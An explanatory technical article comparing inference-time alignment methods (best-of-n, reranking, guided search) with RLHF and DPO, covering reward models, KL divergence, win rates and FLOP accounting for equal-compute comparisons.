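# Best-of-n, Reranking and Guided Search Compared with RLHF and DPO at Equal Compute

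## The two routes to alignment and what an equal comparison means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns. It therefore gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and researchers call this distribution over responses a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Training on a large body of text produces a policy that continues documents plausibly, but a plausible continuation is often a poor answer. In this literature, alignment is the further work of obtaining responses that people prefer.

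Developers can align a model in two ways, which *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) calls training-time and inference-time alignment. Training-time alignment changes the model's weights so that a single response is better on average. Inference-time alignment keeps the weights and uses extra computation on each prompt. In its simplest version, it draws several responses, scores them and returns the best. Both can aim at the same scores, so they can be compared by how many draws from the original model match one draw from the altered model. Published estimates range from about three to about a million. Some of that spread comes from the task, and some from what the researchers held equal in the comparison.

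### Changing the weights

Both routes start from the *reference policy*, which is the model after fine-tuning and before optimisation against human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard sequence. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on responses that people wrote, collect human comparisons of its outputs, and optimise it against those comparisons. Tuning penalises the model for moving away from the reference policy, and best-of-n draws all its candidates from that policy.

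The comparisons feed a *reward model*. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so raters see pairs. Liu and colleagues give a real pair, from a dataset called PRISM. To the question who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer. Developers then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it on many such pairs. The Bradley-Terry rule turns two scores into a predicted preference:

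$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference counts. The learned score is a *proxy reward*. The true preference it approximates is the *gold reward*, which nobody observes directly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the policy. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this step, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable, with a limit on how far any one update can go. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a newer algorithm for the same job. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

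$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for the policy's distance from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence (explained below). Training takes a lot of compute because it requires repeatedly generating and scoring new responses. After training, the developers no longer need the reward model, and generating a response takes the same compute as before.

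Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and the sampling loop. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the same objective. That objective has an exact solution, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. The solution can be rearranged to express the reward through the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry rule makes it possible to train the policy directly on the preference pairs. On the pair above, a DPO step increases the Ramaphosa answer's probability, relative to the reference policy, by more than the Zuma answer's. However, the pairs usually come from earlier or other models, which Lambert gives as one proposed reason why DPO has a lower ceiling than RL-based methods. DPO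 also leaves no separate reward model behind, so comparing it with best-of-n requires a reward model from elsewhere, and training that model takes compute.

### Choosing among outputs

*Best-of-n*, or reranking, draws n independent responses, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the one that scored 0.7. Lambert points out that this does not change the model, but we can still measure how far the returned responses have moved from the reference policy, which is why a comparison with PPO makes sense.

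Giving both routes the same reward model is not enough to make a comparison equal, because best-of-n and RLHF use its scores differently. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a positive constant changes none of its choices, as Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. In RLHF, multiplying the scores by ten is equivalent to cutting β to a tenth, which produces a different policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

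*Guided search* uses scores during generation. Suppose the model writes the next 32 tokens in four versions, a scorer rates the four partial responses, and the search keeps the best and continues from it. A 256-token response takes eight such rounds. That is 1,024 generated tokens, the same as best-of-4, but 32 scoring calls instead of four. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) separates methods that follow one path from tree searches, which explore several branches and use more compute. The weak point is scoring unfinished text, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) attributes misaligned results to it. That paper also classifies best-of-n as "reward-guided search", so the label alone does not show which method a paper means. Sampling methods also depend on the reference policy producing good candidates. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tries to get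 around this limit by using the reward model's gradients to steer generation.

### One prompt, both ways

In the South African example, now with invented numbers, the reference policy gives the right name in half of its responses, and half of those correct responses include the reminder that office-holders change. The tuned policy gives the right name 90% of the time and always includes the reminder, because the preferred answers in its training data often did.

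The tuned policy reads the prompt, writes one response and stops. It is right nine times in ten.

For best-of-16, the reference policy samples sixteen responses to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The reward model scores each response given the prompt, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If each response independently has a 50% chance of being correct and the reward model ranks every correct response above every wrong one, the user sees a wrong answer only when all sixteen are wrong, about once in 65,000 attempts.

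Now suppose the reward model is flawed, and one in twenty of the reference policy's responses is a confident, detailed, wrong answer that the reward model scores above all others. Best-of-4 is then right 77% of the time, and no other n does better, so none reaches 90%. PPO against the same flawed scores might not have reached 90% either. Best-of-16 is right 44% of the time, which is worse than a single draw from the reference policy, because sixteen draws include at least one of these wrong answers 56% of the time. This is *overoptimisation*, in which raising the proxy reward past some point lowers the gold reward.

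### KL divergence, win rate and the exchange rate

*KL divergence* measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the new policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that the two policies are identical. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The South African question is such a case if one ignores the reminder. Best-of-2 gives the right answer three times in four, which makes right answers 1.5 times as probable as before and wrong ones half as probable. The divergence is therefore 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. Researchers want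 a small divergence because it suggests that the model has kept its other abilities.

*Win rate* is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response to another's. Sriraman and Block count a tie as half a win. In the same example, best-of-2 beats a single reference response in 37.5% of cases (it is right and the reference is wrong) and ties in 50%, so its win rate is 62.5%. A policy compared with itself scores 50%. Some evaluations use a strong outside model such as GPT-4 as the opponent, and a 60% win rate is much harder to reach against that model than against the reference policy.

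The third quantity, the *exchange rate*, comes from *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), a study of image generators. It is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the reference policy does at least as well as one sample from the tuned policy. With the sound reward model, best-of-3 is right 87.5% of the time and best-of-4 almost 94%, so the exchange rate is 4 against a tuned policy that is right 90% of the time. The table summarizes the example, with a judge and a reward model that both look only at the name.

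| | Samples per prompt | Right answers | Win rate against reference | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 75% | 62.5% | 0.13 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 93.8% | 71.9% | 0.46 |
| Tuned policy | 1 | 90% | 70% | 0.99 |

The tuned policy needs a quarter as many samples as best-of-4, but its win rate is slightly lower and it has moved more than twice as far from the reference policy. Most of that distance comes from the reminder, which the tuned policy now adds to every right answer and which doesn't affect the judge's decisions.

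### Four meanings of "equal"

Comparing tuned and untuned models at an equal number of samples is the easiest comparison to arrange, and it favours tuning. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by reinforcement learning on 398 prompts, using images of 512 by 512 pixels. An image passed only if two automatic judges, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters and an object detector, both accepted it. With one image per prompt, the tuned model passed on 68.0% of prompts and the untuned model on 41.2%.

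Equal-compute comparisons usually count FLOPs (floating-point operations). The number of samples is a poor substitute because responses differ in length, scoring also takes compute, and tuning uses compute before the first user arrives. Bhatnagar's best-of-16, with a separate 8-billion-parameter vision-language model choosing the image, reached 58.8% with 16.4 times the compute of generating one image. At that rate, a tuned model that generates one image per prompt makes up for each 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. A service that expects fewer prompts uses less compute with best-of-16 but gets somewhat worse images. Scoring each image took only 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.75 seconds to generate it. Scoring text may take a larger share of the compute because the reward model can be as large as the generator.

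Comparing methods at equal KL divergence leaves out compute. Researchers plot reward or win rate against KL to see which method scores higher at the same distance from the reference policy. Best-of-n tends to do well on this measure, and Beirami and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which it even beats KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that PPO typically moves much further from the reference policy in KL than best-of-n does. A method can therefore win clearly at equal KL while using many times more compute per response.

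The last option is to fix the win rate and compare how much KL or how many FLOPs each method needs to reach it. The exchange rate is a comparison of this type, measured in samples. The verdict on a method can be mixed. *Faster WIND* (2024) cites a proof that best-of-n, with n chosen well, comes close to maximising a win-rate objective, but gives the compute needed to draw n samples for every prompt as the reason to seek an alternative. The number of samples needed also depends on the task. For programs that draw pictures, *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that matching reinforcement learning would take about a million samples, a figure based on straight lines fitted to the measured curves.

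### Selector and judge

Best-of-n involves a *selector*, which picks one of the n responses, and a *judge*, which decides how good that response is. If one model does both, the results won't show its mistakes. In the flawed example above, the reward model would score best-of-16 very highly even though the user got a wrong answer more than half the time.

Bhatnagar has the clearest evidence that this matters in practice. For each prompt, people and automatic judges evaluated the same two images, one that a selector chose from sixteen untuned samples and one from the tuned model. People scored best-of-16 5.5 points below the tuned model. The object detector, which resembles the reward used in tuning, scored it 10.8 points below, while the vision-language judge, which resembles the selector, scored it 0.5 points above. The vision-language judge passed 34.7% of the wrong images picked by the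 selector, against 18.8% of the tuned model's wrong images. The selector had already preferred each of its picks to fifteen others, so the remaining errors were ones that similar models miss.

The number of untuned images needed to match one tuned image also depends on the selector. With a perfect selector, which uses the judges' own verdicts, the number was 7.5 (interpolated between whole numbers). With the real selector, 32 were not enough. Experiments on text can likewise keep the selector separate from the judge. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), reward models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters selected among up to 256 responses from policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the results on 500 prompts. The larger reward model is the weaker check because it may make the same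 errors as the selectors.

### Using both

Developers can also apply best-of-n to a tuned policy. In Bhatnagar's test, with the same selector and judges as before, best-of-16 raised the tuned model from 68.0% to 77.8%, 19 points above the untuned model with best-of-16. A developer who can generate sixteen samples per prompt therefore does better by combining the two routes than by using either alone.

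Developers can also combine the two routes during training. *Faster WIND* describes distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model to imitate the output of best-of-n so that it needs only one sample instead of many. Inference-aware fine-tuning, which *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) covers, instead keeps best-of-n permanently and trains the policy to work well with it. Because only one of the n responses needs to be good, the policy can vary the others, so a test that draws a single sample would underestimate its performance with best-of-n.

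## Counting the compute, including the reward model

With the same 7-billion-parameter generator, the same prompt and n fixed at 16, best-of-n can use 12 or 32 times as much compute as a response from the tuned policy, depending on the size of the reward model and how much computation the candidates share. Guided search can use from 7 to about 2,100 times as much. All of these multiples follow from one rule about how many FLOPs a model needs per token.

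### One response

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices. To process a token, the model multiplies each entry by an input value and adds the product to a running total, so each parameter accounts for two operations. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 2P FLOPs per token. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its weights, and P then counts only that part.) The model processes the $T_p$ tokens of the prompt and then the $T_o$ tokens of its own output, so one response costs about

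$$C_1 = 2P\,(T_p+T_o)$$

A generator with 7 billion parameters needs 2 × 7 billion × 500, or $7.0\times10^{12}$, FLOPs to process a 200-token prompt and generate a 300-token response. The figure is the same for the tuned policy and the reference policy.

The formula assumes that the model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every token it writes. In the example, it would process 104,850 tokens instead of 500, so the response would take about 210 times as much compute. Standard inference software keeps the cache, but some published compute estimates leave it out.

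The formula also omits the part of attention that compares each token with every earlier one, which grows with the square of the text's length. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, count 4d FLOPs per pair of tokens in each layer, where d is the size of each token's vector. For a typical 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers and a d of 4,096, this adds about 1% to the compute for a 500-token text and about 30% for a 16,000-token text. The 2P rule is accurate enough for ordinary chat responses but underestimates the compute for long reasoning.

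### Best-of-n

Generating sixteen responses separately would take $16C_1$. Because they share a prompt, the generator can process it once, keep the cache and write all sixteen responses from it. Generation then takes $2P(T_p+nT_o)$ FLOPs, which is $7.0\times10^{13}$ in the example, or ten times the compute for one response.

Scoring comes on top. The reward model writes no text, so its whole cost is one pass over the $T_p+T_o$ tokens of the prompt and one response, or $2P_{rm}(T_p+T_o)$ FLOPs, where $P_{rm}$ is its parameter count. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, use the same two formulas to compare ways of selecting and revising solutions to mathematics problems. Adding n scoring passes and dividing by the cost of one response gives

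$$\frac{C_{\text{best-of-}n}}{C_1}=\frac{T_p+nT_o}{T_p+T_o}+n\,\frac{P_{rm}}{P}$$

In the example, generation contributes 10. Scoring contributes 16/7, or about 2.3, if the reward model has 1 billion parameters, and 16 if it has 7 billion. If the generator processes the prompt separately for each candidate, generation contributes 16 instead of 10.

| Method (7-billion-parameter generator, 200 + 300 tokens) | FLOPs | Multiple of one tuned response |
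|---|---|---|
| Tuned policy, one response | $7.0\times10^{12}$ | 1 |
| Best-of-16, shared prompt, 1-billion reward model | $8.6\times10^{13}$ | 12 |
| Best-of-16, shared prompt, 7-billion reward model | $1.8\times10^{14}$ | 26 |
| Best-of-16, nothing shared, 7-billion reward model | $2.2\times10^{14}$ | 32 |
| Token-level guidance, 7-billion reward model, with cache | $5.2\times10^{13}$ | 7 |
| Token-level guidance, 7-billion reward model, no scoring cache | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | 2,100 |

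At these lengths, a reward model with more than about 4.4 billion parameters uses more compute than the generator. Developers who make the reward model the same size as the policy will therefore use most of their best-of-n compute on scoring.

The reward model can cache the prompt too. In the example this only cuts the total from 26 to 20, because the prompt is short. Suppose the user pastes in a document and the prompt has 4,000 tokens. Best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model then takes 18 times the compute of one response if the reward model processes the document for every candidate, and about 4 times if it processes the document once. Long prompts greatly reduce the compute of best-of-n relative to a single response, but only when both models cache the prompt.

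### Scoring during generation

Token-level guidance runs the reward model at every step. Suppose the method takes the generator's ten most probable next tokens, scores the text so far with each one added, and uses the scores to choose one. The generator does no extra work, since a single pass produces the probabilities of all possible next tokens. But the reward model has to compute 3,000 scores for a 300-token response.

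Caching in the reward model reduces compute without changing the text returned. With a cache, the reward model processes one new token per score. Together with the prompt, that makes 3,200 tokens, or 6.4 times the compute of one response, and the generator's work brings the total to 7.4 times. Without a cache, the reward model reprocesses the prompt and the partial response for each score, about 350 tokens on average. The 3,000 passes then cover just over a million tokens, and the total is about 2,100 times the compute of one response.

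Scoring blocks of text falls between these cases. With sixteen versions of each 50-token block, the generator writes as many tokens over six rounds as it does for best-of-16. If both models keep a cache, the reward model also processes each of those tokens once, and the total compute is 20 times that of one response, the same as best-of-16 with full caching. If the reward model starts again from the prompt at every round, the total rises to 82 times. Separately, some search methods save compute by having the generator write fewer tokens.

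Compute therefore depends on the implementation as much as on the method. If a paper reports only the number of candidates and scoring calls, readers cannot tell whether the reward model used a small share of the compute or nearly all of it.

### What papers charge for a score

Published FLOP counts treat scoring differently. Bilal and colleagues count 2P for every token the reward model processes, as in the formula above. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers, as reward models are usually called in work on mathematics, that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. It counts 2P for every token the verifier writes and nothing for the solution it processes first. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to reward models that output a single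 number, so each score counts as 2P however long the response is. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) counts 4P per call to cover the overhead of invoking the reward model.

The table applies each rule to the sixteen scores in the example, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and no scoring cache. The figure for written assessments is based on lengths of one or two times that of the response, the ratios that Singhi and colleagues use.

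| Source | Charge per score | Sixteen scores, as a multiple of one tuned response |
|---|---|---|
| Bilal and colleagues | 2P for each token processed | 16 |
| Singhi and colleagues | 2P for each token written | 9.6 to 19.2 |
| Son and colleagues | 4P | 0.06 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2P | 0.03 |

Leaving out the input moderately understates the compute for a verifier that writes several hundred tokens. A reward model writes nothing, so nearly all of its compute goes to processing the input, and counting each score as one token understates that compute by a factor equal to the text's length in tokens. Counting one token per score is correct only for token-level guidance with a cache, where each score requires processing just one new token.

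How a paper counts the reward model's compute can change what "equal budget" means. Son and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer competition mathematics questions in 55 languages and a 72-billion-parameter reward model to select among its responses. At an average of 921 tokens per response, they estimate that best-of-2 takes $6.1\times10^{12}$ FLOPs, with 9% from the reward model. Counting every response token the reward model processes raises the total to $2.7\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, 44 times as much, with 98% from the reward model.

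The paper used the lower figure, 4P, to set a matching budget for "budget forcing", which makes a single model reason for a set number of tokens. The budget matching best-of-2 was about 2,048 tokens, but it would have been about 90,000 under the higher figure. The finding that the methods perform similarly at comparable inference FLOPs therefore depends on using 4P. A small model might not have made good use of 90,000 tokens, so the ranking could be the same under the higher figure, but the experiment doesn't test that.

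The same correction does less damage to the count by Chen and colleagues. They study a search that keeps $B_1$ partial solutions, branches each into $B_2$ continuations and calls the reward model every g steps. With L steps per solution and T tokens per step, their total is

$$2B_1\frac{L}{g}\left[T\,(g-1+B_2)\,P+\alpha B_2P_{rm}\right]$$

The first part in the brackets is generation. Only the last step in each cycle branches, so the generator writes fewer tokens when g is larger. The second part is scoring, and setting α to 1 gives 2P per score. The main experiments pair a 7-billion-parameter generator with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model. If that reward model keeps a cache and its compute is counted for every token, it adds about a fifth to the generation compute at every value of g. The totals rise, but the percentage savings from scoring less often stay almost the same.

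Compute can also be measured in dollars. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) adds up what a provider would charge for all input and output tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, it uses prices of $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million output tokens, whereas the FLOP rule treats input and output alike. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it uses $0.20 per million for both. Prices include costs that a FLOP count misses, but they also reflect providers' pricing decisions, and here the smaller model costs more per token.

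### Scores and written verdicts

A discriminative reward model scores a response in one pass over the text. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the response and then gives a verdict. If a 7-billion-parameter generative verifier in the example processes 500 tokens and writes 600 to assess a response, each assessment takes 2.2 times the compute of one response. Sixteen assessments take 35 times the compute of one response, and generating the responses brings the total to 45, compared with 26 for the discriminative reward model of the same size.

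Montgomery and colleagues measured the compute used by both kinds of reward model on the same task. The problems came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, which can be checked against an answer key. For each problem, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 32 solutions of up to 16,000 tokens, which took $2.0\times10^{16}$ FLOPs on average. Scoring all 32 with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative reward model took $4.1\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, or 2.0% of the compute for generation. They then ran Heimdall, a generative verifier trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Assessing each solution once took $3.1\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, over 50% more than writing the solutions and nearly 76 times as much as the discriminative scoring.

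The 2.0% is low for two reasons. The reward model has about a twentieth of the generator's parameters, which would make its share 4.7% if it processed every generated token, and it processes only the final write-up of each solution, not the reasoning. A discriminative reward model with 32 billion parameters would have taken about 44% of generation compute on the same text. The 2.0% therefore doesn't apply when the reward model is as large as the policy and must process the whole response, as is common in work on human preferences.

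Scoring that used little compute was also less accurate on its own. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave 60.8% correct answers, against 51.9% for a single solution. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model, gave 66.6%, and a method that combined votes with scores gave 69.1%. At equal compute, combinations of this kind beat the generative verifier by 6.1 points at $5\times10^{15}$ FLOPs per problem and by 2.5 points at $1\times10^{16}$. With two written assessments per solution, the generative verifier was more accurate only above $2.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. Below that, generating more solutions was a better use of compute than more checking, because a verifier can't pick a correct answer that the generator never produced.

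Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller models, and their results show how sample counts can mislead. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write up to 256 solutions of at most 1,024 tokens to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a fine-tuned copy of the same model assess them in up to 2,048 tokens. With 32 assessments per solution, the verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. By their count, though, each of those solutions took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one. Measured by compute, the verifier needed 8 times as much as majority voting to first match it, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8 points over the best result from voting.

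Majority voting needs answers that can match exactly, which open-ended requests, such as for a letter or an explanation, rarely produce. Best-of-n for human preferences therefore has to rely on the reward model alone, and we can't tell from the mathematics results how much a generative verifier would help. The verifier's compute estimates still apply, since they depend only on the number of tokens and parameters.

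A large discriminative reward model can use as much compute as a generative one. Bilal and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter reward model to choose among eight solutions from generators of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the smallest generator, scoring one solution takes as much compute as writing about 21 more. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this scoring raised the generator's accuracy from 29.4% with majority voting to 29.6%. The gain was larger on a smaller competition set, from 17.5% to 25.0%, but that set is small enough for a few problems to account for it. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, scoring took less than 5 times as much compute as generation and raised accuracy on the 500 problems from 79.0% to 81.0%.

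### Reusing the generator's own computation

A reward model can reuse what the generator computed while producing a response. The reward model in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) has about 2 million parameters and takes as input the generator's hidden states, the internal vectors computed for each token. It uses only the vector at the end of each reasoning step. Compared with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that processes the text, it needs roughly 100,000 times fewer FLOPs per candidate. A factor of 3,500 comes from its smaller size, and the rest largely from processing a few dozen vectors instead of every token. In the running example, scoring then takes negligible compute, and best-of-16 takes ten times the compute of one response.

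Li and Zhu tested the small model as the selector for best-of-8, using generators of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and checking the selected answers against known ones. It nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the larger model did better on harder sets, especially competition problems. The small model also needs training on samples from the particular generator, labeled as correct or incorrect, and the tests cover only mathematics.

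A related scorer has been less consistent on safety. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) attached simple linear classifiers to the policy's hidden states and used them as the selector in best-of-n. They measured safety with two classifiers of about 7 and 8 billion parameters. For Llama 2 7B, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 41.1% to 25.1%, about the same as DPO's 25.7%. For the 13-billion version, it fell only from 38.4% to 36.3%, while DPO again reached 25.7%. The selector itself adds almost no compute, but the paper gives no n for this test, so the total compute behind the 7-billion result is hard to estimate.

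Generative verifiers can save compute by assessing several responses together. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each write 128 solutions per problem and score their own solutions in random groups of four, with new groups each round. The model processes the prompt once per group and writes one assessment for all four candidates. In the running example, each candidate would take 500 tokens instead of 1,100 if the assessment stayed at 600 tokens, which is optimistic. On mathematics, code and puzzles, scoring in groups matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the strongest alternative and cost 17% to 42% less in dollars.

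However, using more compute for scoring stopped helping after a point. Repeated assessments made the rankings more consistent, but some wrong solutions kept scoring above correct ones. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that such systematic errors make up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as compute grows. Errors of this kind also drive overoptimisation. Final accuracy stayed an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 128.

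### Training compute and the break-even point

Training costs about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and about 4 for the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. PPO's sampling and scoring come on top. In the running example, with a 7-billion reward model, one training response costs $7.0\times10^{12}$ FLOPs to write, the same again to score and $2.1\times10^{13}$ for one update, or five times a served response, before the other networks that PPO uses. Deng and colleagues put DPO at 2.0 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning, and a version that samples eight new responses per prompt and scores them with a 7-billion reward model at 688 times. The second figure assumes no cache and charges 256 full passes for each sampled response. With one pass per response, their own sum comes to about 8 times. Tuning pays back its compute after

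$$N^*=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{best-of-}n}-C_1}$$

responses, provided that best-of-n and the tuned policy give equally good ones. A PPO run on a million responses in the example costs $3.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, and best-of-16 with the 7-billion reward model costs $1.75\times10^{14}$ more per response than the tuned policy, so the run breaks even after 200,000 responses. Bhatnagar's figure for image generators is a measured version of the same quantity. If best-of-n needs a new reward model and the alternative is DPO, the cost of training that reward model comes off $C_{\text{train}}$. A reward model of the policy's size, trained on the same pairs, costs nearly as much as the DPO run itself, so DPO can break even after very few responses.

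## What theory predicts at equal KL and equal win rate

The compute for best-of-n follows from n and the sizes of the models. The improvement in the returned response depends on the reward model, the judge and the reference policy, but under some simplifying assumptions it depends only on n. Two formulas, one for win rate and one for KL divergence, then predict how many samples best-of-n needs to match an ideally tuned policy.

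### The win rate of best-of-n

Suppose that the selector and the judge use the same scores and that no two responses tie. To compare best-of-4 with the reference policy, draw four responses for best-of-4 and a fifth for its opponent. All five come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-4 loses only when the fifth is the best, which happens one time in five, so its win rate is 80%. For any n, the win rate w is

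$$w=\frac{n}{n+1},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n=\frac{w}{1-w}$$

A 90% win rate corresponds to n = 9 and a 99% win rate to n = 99. Halving the share of losses takes roughly twice as many samples.

Ties lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most n/(n+1), and that it falls short of this limit by at most (n−1)δ/2 if no response has a probability above δ. Ties matter most for short factual answers. In the South African example, best-of-4 wins 71.9% of the time instead of 80%, and no value of n raises the win rate above 75%.

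The same counting argument works against stronger opponents. If the opponent's responses are as good as best-of-k from the reference policy, best-of-n has n of the n+k draws and wins n/(n+k) of the time. When k = 4, best-of-n wins 50% of the time with n = 4 and 80% with n = 16. Best-of-n therefore wins 50% of head-to-head comparisons with a tuned policy when n equals the exchange rate. An outside model such as GPT-4 may give responses that the reference policy almost never produces, in which case no value of k matches it. Sriraman and Block extend their win-rate results to other opponents only if those opponents are close enough to the reference policy.

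### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Let u be the share of reference responses that a given response beats. For a random reference response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has a u below some value t only if all n draws do, which has probability $t^n$. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a response by $nu^{n-1}$. With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as probable and a median response half as probable. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, which gives

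$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table applies both formulas. Its last column uses the running example from the section on compute, with the 7-billion-parameter reward model and a shared prompt.

| n | Win rate against reference | KL divergence (nats) | Compute, as a multiple of one tuned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 7 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 26 |
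| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 1,600 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.00 | 96,000 |

For large n, the KL is close to log n − 1, so n is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}+1}$. Each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7, so moving from 5.9 to 10 nats takes about sixty times as much compute.

Win rate against the reference policy barely changes between best-of-1,000 and best-of-60,000. On a 500-prompt test, best-of-1,000 would lose about one comparison in every two runs, and best-of-60,000 would lose almost none. Researchers comparing methods in this range need a stronger opponent or a measure such as KL.

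### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Many papers have used log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. In the example with two equally likely answers, a policy can at most double the probability of the right answer, so its KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and grows without limit as n increases.

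This happens because responses repeat, and once the draws include the right answer several times, further copies change nothing. More generally, we can simulate any reference policy by drawing the share u uniformly between 0 and 1 and giving each response an interval as wide as its probability, with better responses higher up. The formula is exact for the largest of n draws of u. Turning u into a response merges all the values in an interval, and merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but can't raise it.

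The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a million, this bound is 0.0005 nats for best-of-16 and 2 nats for best-of-1,000, though the latter is pessimistic. In simulations with equally likely responses, the formula was badly wrong only when n approached the number of possible responses.

Long free-form answers usually meet the condition, but short ones may not. Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts with Gemma 9B, scoring responses by their probability under the model or by their brevity. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overestimated the KL at n of about 20. They propose an estimator based on the reference policy's probability of the returned response. This estimator stayed close to the true KL in their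 examples, but it becomes noisy when a rare response decides the outcome.

Reward-KL curves that use the formula therefore show best-of-n at too high a KL, so its true curve is at least as good as the published one.

### The ideal tuned policy

The exact solution to the RLHF objective, which the first section described in words, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

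Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and the resulting policy π* is the exponentially tilted reference policy. If one response scores β higher than another, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other by e. Any other policy π scores lower on the objective by exactly β KL(π‖π*), so the solution is unique. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy within the same KL limit and within ε of the best average reward has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from the tilted policy, so two very different policies can't both be nearly optimal at the same KL.

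PPO and GRPO train toward this policy, and so does DPO if the Bradley-Terry rule describes the preferences correctly. The theorems compare best-of-n with the best possible tuned policy, but actual training may stop well short of it.

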